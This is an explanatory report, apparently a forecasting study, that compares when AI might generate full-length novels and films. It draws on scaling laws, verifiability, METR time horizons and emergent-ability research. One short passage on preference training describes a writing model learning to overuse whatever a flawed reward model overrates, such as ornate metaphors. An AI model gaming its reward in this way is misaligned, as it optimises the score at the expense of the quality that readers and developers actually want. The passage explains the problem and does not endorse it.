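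| Estimated human time | Share of tasks that were hard for the models |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Tasks that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, which is the opposite of what the popular version of Moravec's paradox implies. The paradox still gets some support, because only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for the models. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the need to perceive the screen and interact with it.

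Moravec's paradox is hard to apply to video and books. Humans didn't evolve to generate video, but viewers' visual skills are ancient and let them notice when a glass falls wrongly, so the standard for generated video is very high. Writing a novel depends on language, which is recent in evolutionary terms, but also on understanding other people, which Moravec ranked among the hardest abilities for computers to match.

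### Training material

Models learn from examples, so tasks with plenty of examples should fall early. Text and video are both plentiful. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion tokens. Several years ago, YouTube users were uploading about 500 hours of video a minute, or roughly 260 million hours a year. At HunyuanVideo's rate of 21,600 tokens per second of video, one year of uploads comes to about 20 quadrillion tokens, more than 1,000 times Llama 3's training text.

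Far less of the video is usable. Much of it is repetitive or badly filmed, other people own the rights, and hardly any has an accurate description of each shot. Developers have to filter the footage and then get another model to write captions. Plain text needs no captions, because the model learns by predicting the next token, which is already in the text.

Complete works are much scarcer. Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used, had just under 200,000 titles, including non-fiction. Even 200,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training text.

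Learning to produce a long work depends on the number of separate examples of its whole structure. A collection of T tokens contains T/L stretches of length L, so the 26 billion tokens contain 52 million passages of 500 tokens but only 200,000 novels. A single novel gives a model 130,000 chances to learn which token comes next and perhaps hundreds of examples of conversation, but only one example of an ending that resolves its opening. Similarly, a 90-minute film contains 360 clips of 15 seconds but is only one example of a whole film. There are probably fewer feature films than novels, and processing a whole film takes far more computing.

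Erdil nevertheless counts novels as a task with abundant data, comparing the training material with what a person could see in a lifetime. Someone who reads a novel a week for 50 years gets through 2,600, and Books3 held more than 70 times as many books. This comparison supports his view only if models learn about as much from each book as people do, and he also argues that the brain's algorithms are better for some skills. Models can also learn about plots from summaries, reviews and short stories.

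Having a lot of data isn't enough to make a task fall early. Tesla collects recordings from millions of cars, yet its self-driving software has improved much more slowly than AI for mathematics or programming. A machine also may not need human examples at all. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, because it could use the rules to determine who had won each game.

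### Tasks that a program can check

AlphaZero used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, gets a score and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If a program can work out the score, the task is verifiable. For a mathematics problem, a common procedure looks like this:

1. The model writes, say, 16 solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
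3. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these differences.

If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, which removes one of the main limits on training data.

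The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five helpful conditions:

- People agree about what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely tracks quality.
- The score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

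Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties, while writing a novel has almost none. Reading a 100,000-word novel at 250 words a minute takes six hours and 40 minutes, and two readers may still disagree about whether it is good.

Progress in mathematics and programming has been very fast. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points and took up to three days on some problems. A year later, a DeepMind model scored 35 within the contestants' time limit. The Putnam results described in the previous section followed within months.

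METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons on programming tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November (METR, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

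According to METR, models perform substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. This is good evidence that how work is checked matters, because the comparison is within one kind of work. Progress in fiction is hard to measure because automatic judges are inconsistent, as Yang and Jin found. AI fiction could therefore be improving faster than it appears to be.

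Wei's evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for Moravec's paradox. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which leaves few of them for comparison. His claim that AI will solve every easy-to-verify task applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", so an unsolved task doesn't refute it. Still, Narayanan, who rejects Moravec's paradox, also suggests that a lack of verifiers may explain why AI is worse at legal argument than at chess.

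Image generation is the clearest case where the rule fails. No program can reliably check whether a picture is beautiful, but image generators were among the first big successes of generative AI. They learned by imitating billions of examples, as GPT-3 did with prose. Verifiability matters most when a developer wants a model to improve beyond what imitation can teach it.

### Training on people's preferences

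Developers can replace the automatic check with a prediction of what people will like. People pick the passage they prefer from each pair, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from their choices to give each passage a score r. Developers usually assume that the probability that someone prefers passage A to passage B is 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)). If A scores one point more than B, readers should choose A about 73% of the time. The writing model then trains on these scores as it would on scores from an automatic check.

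Reward models for fiction are much less reliable than proof checkers. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein and colleagues trained reward models on almost 44,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best ones matched people's preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model they tested. A writing model trained against such a reward model will tend to produce whatever the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores ornate metaphors slightly too highly, the writing model learns to overuse them.

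In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata tried to train a model without human ratings. The model reads information about a novel so far and reasons about what should happen next. Its training score measures how much this reasoning raises the probability that a language model gives to the author's actual next chapter. In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the resulting chapters on almost every measure. The method makes any published novel usable for reinforcement learning, but it penalises a good twist if the author chose a different one, and it trains the model one chapter at a time.

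Preferences take much less time to collect for video clips than for novels. A person can compare two 15-second clips in 30 seconds, but comparing two 100,000-word novels takes more than 13 hours, long enough to judge 1,600 pairs of clips. Even a 90-minute film takes less than a quarter of the time needed to read one of those novels. ByteDance was already training its first Seedance model on preference scores in 2025.

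### Task length

A forecaster could also expect machines to master short tasks first. In METR's model, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, where β measures how strongly length affects difficulty. With a typical β of 0.6, that factor is about 1.8. An AI with a one-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

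METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this approach to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
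| Tesla's self-driving | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use was at a much lower level but improving at a similar rate. Epoch AI noted that the median task in the original OSWorld benchmark takes a person about 112 seconds, yet the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of the tasks. Models could already complete half of the programming tasks that take a person an hour. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That may not explain the similar results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

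METR put computer use about two years behind programming and mathematics. This agrees with the doubling times, since closing a 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each. The estimate is rough, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume a value for β.

METR updated its software figures in January 2026, giving a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. But its tracker has no newer comparison across domains, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November paper, still uses the 2025 figures for computer use. Repeating the comparison would be hard because few benchmarks report how long people take, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out. The software figures can't replace it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) stresses that a horizon is tied to METR's particular set of tasks, and the paper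 describes all 228 of them as software engineering.

The length of a work can also be a bad measure of how long the task is. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for videos at least 15 times as long. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. Making a long film does require more decisions, so these results don't show that films are easy to generate.

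Whether the work can be split up also matters. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the work on a level B film likewise consists of separate short shots, but at level C the machine also has to keep track of how they connect.

If tasks fall in order of human working time, books should come before films at level C. Suppose a novel takes its author 1,000 hours, while a film takes 100 people 50 ten-hour days, or 50,000 hours. The film takes 50 times as long, and a horizon that doubles every four months would need nearly two more years to reach it. But many of those hours go on building sets and moving lights, which a video model doesn't need to do. Image generators show how misleading human time can be. In 2022 they took seconds to produce an illustration that would take an artist hours, while GPT-4, released the following year, had a software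 horizon of about four minutes.

### Profiles of mental abilities

Tasks differ in the abilities they need as well as in their length. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models from Google and OpenAI. GPT-4o and one of the six, Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much 19,535 benchmark questions demanded of various abilities, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (a level few people reach). A statistical model then inferred each system's abilities from the questions it got right. A system exceeds a question's demand for an ability when its score is above the question's rating, and each extra point represents about 2.7 times as much ability.

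| Ability | Average score |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 |

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Babies develop it in their first year, so its place at the bottom fits Moravec's paradox well. Social cognition comes second, which doesn't fit the paradox, but a model may do well on written social puzzles because it has seen similar ones in training.

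The ranking is less reliable than the scores suggest. The systems answered 59.0% of questions involving semantic memory correctly and 45.8% of those involving object permanence, so much of the difference in scores comes from the statistical model, which separated object permanence poorly from the other abilities. Prunty and colleagues also don't assume that a given level of demand is equally hard for every ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and the next-best system 2.37, so planning may be improving quickly. None of the six systems was a video generator, so the study doesn't measure how well video models keep track of objects.

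To apply the profile to a task, a forecaster also has to decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, or whether the weakest ability limits performance. Prunty and colleagues' default method amounts to averaging the scores in the table, weighted by importance. If a film needs language, planning and object permanence equally, its average is 2.1. A novel that needs language, social cognition and planning equally averages 3.4. Taking only the weakest ability gives 0.29 for the film and 1.99 for the novel, so books come first under either method. But novelists also have to keep track of objects. Adding object permanence lowers the novel's average to 2.6 and makes its weakest ability the same as the film's, so books stay ahead only if strengths can compensate for weaknesses.

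### Tolerance of error

AI should succeed earlier at tasks where its typical mistakes do little harm. An extra finger in a video clip may be on screen for a second and change nothing that follows. But a novel's plot no longer works if the detective names the killer two chapters before she finds out who it is.

Experiments confirm that viewers often miss visual changes in films. For *Failure to Detect Changes to Attended Objects in Motion Pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons made a short film with nine deliberate continuity errors, including a scarf that disappeared between shots. Only one of ten viewers noticed any of them. In another of their films, one actor replaced another in the middle of an action, and about two thirds of viewers didn't notice.

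Readers can be more alert to contradictions. In *Updating a Mental Model* (1993), Albrecht and O'Brien had people read about a woman who was a strict vegetarian. They read more slowly when, several sentences later, she ordered a cheeseburger. But readers also overlook errors that fit the context. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson showed that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

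These experiments used short films and passages, and audiences may be less forgiving of faults that keep recurring in longer works. Viewers of *Sanxingdui* complained about characters whose appearance changed. A feature film also has many more chances to go wrong. At six seconds a shot, a 90-minute film contains 900 shots. If each has a 2% chance of a visible fault, the film will have about 18 faults and almost no chance of having none, so it needs an audience that tolerates them. A 30-chapter novel with the same chance of a serious contradiction in each chapter has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing none, so it may not need such a tolerant audience.

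A single error can break a program or ruin a proof, but AI has improved very quickly at both programming and mathematics. An automatic check can find the error, and the model can try again. Low tolerance for mistakes seems to delay AI mainly where mistakes are hard to find, as in a novel, or dangerous to make, as in driving.

### Applying the properties to video and books

The table shows which of the two each property favours, for a short piece and for a full-length work from one request.

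| Property | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the skill | Books | Books, weakly |
| Gap between ordinary people and the best | No clear order | No clear order |
| Training material | No clear order | Books |
| Ease of checking | Video | Video, if people are the judges |
| Human working time | No clear order | Books |
| Profile of abilities | Books | Books |
| Tolerance of error | Video | No clear order |

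More rows favour books than video, but the rows aren't independent. The age of the skill and the profile of abilities both count against video largely because machines are bad at reasoning about physical objects.

At level A, books came first, even though video is easier to check and tolerates more error. Ease of checking could have made little difference at that stage, because GPT-3 learned by imitation. It could matter more at level C, where there are few complete works to imitate.

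Films are cheaper to check than novels, but the saving is probably smaller than the extra cost of generating them. Suppose one round of reinforcement learning uses 16 attempts and human judges paid $20 an hour. At the prices in earlier sections, 16 novels cost about $48 to generate and $2,130 to read. Sixteen films cost about $6,080 to generate, even with no wasted footage, and $480 to watch. In total, the round costs about three times as much for films as for novels.

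## What do scaling laws say about the order across text, images and video?

The task properties in the previous section can suggest which of two abilities should come first, but not how quickly models approach either. Scaling laws measure how quickly models improve, and they favour neither text nor video. Each law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, training data or training compute. When the same formula is used for both, text and video models improve at about the same rate as compute grows. Video models seem to improve far faster in the best-known comparison across kinds of data, but that comparison used a different formula for language.

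### One formula for several kinds of data

The comparison comes from OpenAI. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, described the loss of their models with this formula:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^a

L is the loss, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as the number of parameters or the training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes, because even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty which of several plausible words or pixels comes next. The second term, (x₀/x)^a, is the reducible loss. The constant x₀ is the value of x at which the reducible loss equals 1, and the exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as x grows. Halving the reducible loss takes four times as much compute if a is 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much if a is 0.1.

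The team trained one design, a transformer that predicts one token at a time, on several kinds of data, changing little besides the network's proportions.

- The images were about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to between 8×8 and 32×32 pixels. Each colour value was a token, so a 32×32 image took 3,072 tokens.
- The videos were sequences of 16 frames. A separate network compressed each frame into 256 tokens, for a total of 4,096.
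- The image-text pairs were 32×32 images with captions.
- The mathematics came from a program that generates problems in algebra, calculus, probability and similar topics. Only the tokens in the answers counted towards the loss.

For language, Henighan and colleagues used the existing results from GPT-3.

Multiplying compute by k multiplies the fitted term by k^(−a), so halving the term takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute.

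| Data | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the fitted term |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | about 1.9 million times |
| 32×32 images | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Images with captions | 0.15 to 0.16 | about 75 to 100 times |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | about 60 times |
| 8×8 images | 0.19 | about 40 times |

Books reached level A before video did, and probably level B too. A naive reading of the table suggests the opposite order: halving the term would take about 13,000 times as large an increase in compute for language as for video, so video should have been far ahead of text.

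### The constant missing from the language fit

The naive reading fails because the language formula has no L∞, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The fitted term therefore covers the whole loss for language but only the reducible loss for images and video. Henighan and colleagues left the constant out because they couldn't estimate it meaningfully even with the largest language models of the time.

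Leaving out the constant makes the exponent look smaller. Suppose 31% of a model's loss is reducible and this part falls with an exponent of 0.155. A 1% cut in the reducible part lowers the total by only 0.31%, so the total falls with an exponent of 0.31 × 0.155, or 0.048. Fitting a curve to the total around that point would give the table's exponent for language, although the reducible part was falling about three times as fast.

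Treating video the same way as language reverses the order. Henighan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. After one petaflop-day of training, their fit gives video a loss of 1.17, of which 0.95 is irreducible. Ten times the compute lowers this total loss by about 5% and the language loss by about 10%.

Later work points to the same explanation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling-law fits for language and found that nearly all the fits without an irreducible term have an exponent of about 0.05.

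### Language with the constant included

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a language fit that does include an irreducible term. They trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, then used the results to design a larger one called Chinchilla. Their formula has separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula doesn't mention compute, but its compute exponent follows from four steps:

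1. Training takes about 6ND calculations, so with a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens.
2. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to data or back gains nothing. This requires αA/N^α to equal βB/D^β, so the two terms stay in a fixed proportion and shrink at the same rate.
3. If the best size grows as C^p, the best amount of data grows as C^(1−p). The terms shrink at the same rate only if αp = β(1 − p), which gives p = β/(α + β).
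4. Both terms, and therefore the whole reducible loss, fall as C to the power −αβ/(α + β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' values of α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 give a compute exponent of 0.155, but those values turned out to be somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give an exponent of 0.178. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the same range, 0.155 to 0.178.

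Halving the reducible loss of a language model therefore takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, compared with about 140 times for the 2020 video models. Language now appears to improve slightly faster with compute than video, but the difference is too small to trust. Two estimates of the language exponent, fitted to largely the same training runs, differ by 0.023, while the lower estimate is only 0.015 above the video exponent.

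### What a loss refers to

Even correctly fitted exponents for text and video aren't directly comparable, because they describe improvement at predicting different things. In the 2020 experiment, a video token was one of 4,096 codes for a patch of four by four pixels, and there is no common scale for comparing a better guess about a patch with a better guess about a word. Comparing percentages removes the units but doesn't solve the problem, because halving the reducible loss might make a text's plot much more coherent but only make a video's film grain more accurate. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so an error that affects very few of them, such as a scar on the wrong cheek, has little effect on it.

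Small differences in loss can matter, too. Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to recognise what a picture shows. Larger models did better at this, even at sizes where the loss on the images themselves had almost stopped falling.

The exponent also depends on how researchers prepare the data. For the same set of photographs, it fell from 0.19 at 8×8 pixels to 0.16 at 16×16 and 0.10 at 32×32. For 64×64 images compressed into tokens, it was 0.11 or 0.12, depending on the number of tokens per image. Images therefore improve faster than video at one resolution and more slowly at another, and neither comparison is more correct than the other.

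Extrapolating the fits shows how much the compute needed to model images depends on their resolution. The table gives the compute at which the reducible loss would fall to 1 for an entire image. At that loss, the model would predict such images almost perfectly. For comparison, GPT-3's training took about 3,600 petaflop-days.

| Image size | Petaflop-days needed |
|---|---|
| 8×8 | 1,900 |
| 16×16 | 17 billion |
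| 32×32 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The last two figures are far beyond anything the team tested, so they are best treated as a reason not to apply an exponent from tiny pictures to 720p video.

The 2020 video data were also very limited. They consisted of about 700,000 videos totalling roughly 100 hours, or half a second each on average. Each frame had 64×64 pixels, 1/225 as many as a 720p frame.

### Video laws since 2024

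Newer studies use more realistic footage and diffusion models. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) came partly from Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator. It fitted a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's to models trained on 17-frame clips at 256×256 pixels. The exponents were 0.3188 for model size and 0.2917 for data, which give about 0.152 for compute if compute is roughly proportional to model size times data.

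Their formula predicted the loss of two larger models to within 0.03% and 0.15%. The compute exponent seems fairly robust. When Yin and colleagues repeated the fit with poorly chosen training settings, the size exponent rose to 0.41 and the data exponent fell to 0.25, but the compute exponent calculated from them was still 0.156. The same method gives a compute exponent of 0.172 for single images.

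Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the French car-parts maker Valeo trained more than 200 diffusion models of up to 1.1 billion parameters on 2.5-second clips of dashcam footage. Their paper, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, reports a compute exponent of 0.154.

| Data | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 2022 fit | 0.155 | about 90 times |
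| Language, 2024 refit | 0.178 | about 50 times |
| Video, 2020 | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Video diffusion, 2024 | 0.152 | about 95 times |
| Driving video, 2026 | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Single images, 2024 | 0.172 | about 55 times |

The striking agreement between language and video may be partly a coincidence, because a diffusion model's loss isn't comparable with a language model's.

Besnier and colleagues also used their law to predict the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters before training it. They expected 0.0753 and got 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. But the best 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828 on a similar amount of training, so the larger model achieved less than two thirds of the predicted improvement. The team attributes the shortfall to a change in training settings that it had to make to keep such a large model stable. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports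 a prediction error of only 0.06% for an earlier driving model, which has 1.2 billion parameters and predicts video token by token.

In the driving videos, models with a lower loss stayed consistent for longer. When Besnier and colleagues had their models generate five seconds of a difficult scene, the smallest soon lost track of objects, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model broke down after about 2.5 seconds. The 9-billion-parameter model kept the scene coherent to the end. But a 90-minute film is more than 1,000 times as long, and none of these laws comes from clips longer than 2.5 seconds, so they don't cover even a level A video, which lasts at least ten seconds. Language laws have a similar gap for books, since GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time.

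### Repeating scarce data

Complete films and novels are scarce, so it matters whether a model can learn more by training on the same ones repeatedly. Besnier and colleagues tested this with a video model of 135 million parameters. They cut its footage from 5,500 hours to 55 without changing the total number of clips processed in training, so the model trained on each clip about 200 times. The loss rose by only about 4%. They suspect that repetition works well for diffusion models because training adds different random noise to a clip each time.

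*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that predict images token by token, found much less benefit from repetition. A third pass through the same images was worth only 23% as much as new images, and no number of passes was worth more than doubling the original collection. If the type of model explains the difference, video developers could get more out of a small collection of films than these image results suggest. However, neither study used complete films, and Besnier and colleagues expect larger models trained for longer to need more new footage.

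### Training one model on several kinds of data

Each law so far covers a single modality, but developers increasingly train one model on text, images and sound together. Joint training could affect the order of milestones. If learning from text also makes a model better at pictures, progress on books brings films closer. But text and pictures may instead compete for the model's capacity, in which case improving one may hold back the other.

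Khandelwal and colleagues found mostly competition. They ran 268 experiments with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and estimated how much one modality changes the value of another's training data:

effective tokens = actual tokens × e^(v × h)

Here h is the other modality's share of the training mixture, and v is positive if that modality helps and negative if it interferes. v was estimated at −0.558 for the effect of images on text and −0.583 for the effect of text on images. In a mixture of 90% text and 10% images, the text loses about 5% of its value (e^(−0.0558) ≈ 0.95), while the images lose about 41% (e^(−0.525) ≈ 0.59). The model also performs on images as if it had less than half of its parameters. Sharing a model hurts sound the most. At 10% of the mixture, sound gets the benefit of only about a fifth of the parameters, which is a drawback of using one model to generate both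 pictures and dialogue.

Text hurts the models only at generating images. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated describing images from generating them, text helped with description (v = +0.400) but hurt generation (v = −0.716).

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite for generation. The study kept 50 billion tokens of visual data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. With the added text, the models' pictures matched the written requests better, and the diffusion loss fell. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, the extra text should have made the images worse. The results may conflict because the models in the 2026 study generate pictures by diffusion. If so, that study's more encouraging result is also more relevant to current video generators.

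Evidence on how images affect text is also mixed. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared training with and without the visual content and found a text exponent of 0.198 in both cases. The study kept the mixture fixed, so it shows that the content of the images did not harm text, but leaves open whether giving images a share of the training does. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) found that joint training improved spatial reasoning in text-only tasks, which might help a model writing a novel keep track of where its characters are.

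Studies also disagree about whether a single model can handle text and images equally well as it grows. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) finds that the optimal amount of visual data grows faster than that of text, with the ratio between them rising as the number of parameters to the power 0.57. A model 1,000 times as large would therefore need about 50 times as much visual data relative to text. At a trillion parameters, the visual training would require more data and compute than developers now use for language. Khandelwal and colleagues' exponents don't imply a growing imbalance, since both text and images do best when model size and data grow together.

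The exponents from these joint models vary too much to rank the modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues' size and data exponents give a compute exponent of 0.17 for text, 0.20 for sound and 0.25 for images, so images would improve fastest as compute grows. The exponents they list for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) give only 0.16 for vision, but those models produce text about images rather than images.

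Design choices can change the exponent just as much. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) measured how well models predict text that follows an image. The exponent was about 0.30 when a separate network processed the image first and 0.38 when the main model processed the image itself. That difference of about 0.08 is twice the range in the table of language, image and video laws above. For plain text, the same study found an exponent of about 0.10 with either design, roughly half the figure in *More Than Seeing*.

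### From a lower loss to a finished work

Scaling laws are good evidence that models within one modality will keep improving as long as developers add compute and suitable data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Scaling laws for video have been tested at a much smaller scale, up to 9 billion parameters, but they show no sign of a plateau. They therefore don't support a forecast that books will come first because video models are about to stop improving.

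Turning a scaling law into a date requires knowing how low the loss must go. With an exponent of 0.15, cutting the reducible loss by a quarter takes about 7 times as much compute, halving it takes about 100 times as much, and cutting it by three quarters takes about 10,000 times as much. Nobody knows which of these reductions, if any, would be enough for a film or a novel that people can follow to the end. The choice of exponent matters little by comparison, since moving from the lowest to the highest in the table of language and video laws changes the compute needed to halve the loss by a factor of about three.

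There may not be one such threshold for each modality, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) describes a video model that had a lower loss than a smaller model but did worse on all three measures of whether its videos were correct.

The laws also omit much of what a full-length work needs. They describe models that learn by imitating data. They don't cover the reinforcement learning that has driven recent progress in mathematics, or the programs that plan chapters or choose between takes. They also don't predict budgets. If companies increase spending on video training tenfold a year and on text training threefold, video will improve faster even if the exponents are identical. The scaling laws therefore favour neither films nor books, and a forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them.

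## Why do smooth trends still produce surprising orders?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a milestone is pass or fail, and a small gain in quality can greatly increase how often a long piece of work passes. This increase comes at different times for different tasks, depending on how long they are, how strictly people judge them and whether people can discard failed attempts. New methods also speed up progress on some tasks much more than others, and companies and courts affect which tasks get money and data.

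### From loss to task success

Some tasks, such as adding two large numbers, have one right answer. If a model gives the right token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). If the answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. Each row of the table halves the loss.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average wrong tokens in a five-token answer | Five-token answer all right | 20-token answer all right |
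|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% | almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% | 37% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but someone who tested only whole 20-token answers would see no progress in the first two rows. The long answer reaches each success rate two rows after the short one because it has four times as many tokens and so needs a quarter of the loss. If this loss fell as slowly as the reducible losses in the previous section, cutting it to a quarter would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Two tasks that need the same skill could therefore become possible years apart.

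### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training calculations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute before their scores rose, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

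Their most instructive example is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that predicting one token at a time was the problem and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. Nobody could have told from GPT-3's score whether the design was hopeless or nearly good enough.

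In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. They found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, were measured with one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

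"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the scores for the same answers rose smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing harsh scoring methods.

Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six of their tasks while the scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this didn't explain the jumps or show when a score would start to rise. Using a continuous score doesn't always remove the jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. The probability the models assigned to the right answer improved only after the training loss had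 fallen below a certain level.

Luck may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that they could split into two groups, those that learned the task and those that didn't. The chance that a model learns the task rises gradually with size, but a company that trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

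*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows steady progress. Milestone forecasters can mostly leave that question open, because they usually care about the harsh score. A level C novel counts only if a reader can follow it to the end, however good the individual sentences are. But forecasters can still use Schaeffer and colleagues' work, because a score with partial credit can reveal progress long before the milestone.

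### How well do researchers predict task scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different models and more answer choices.

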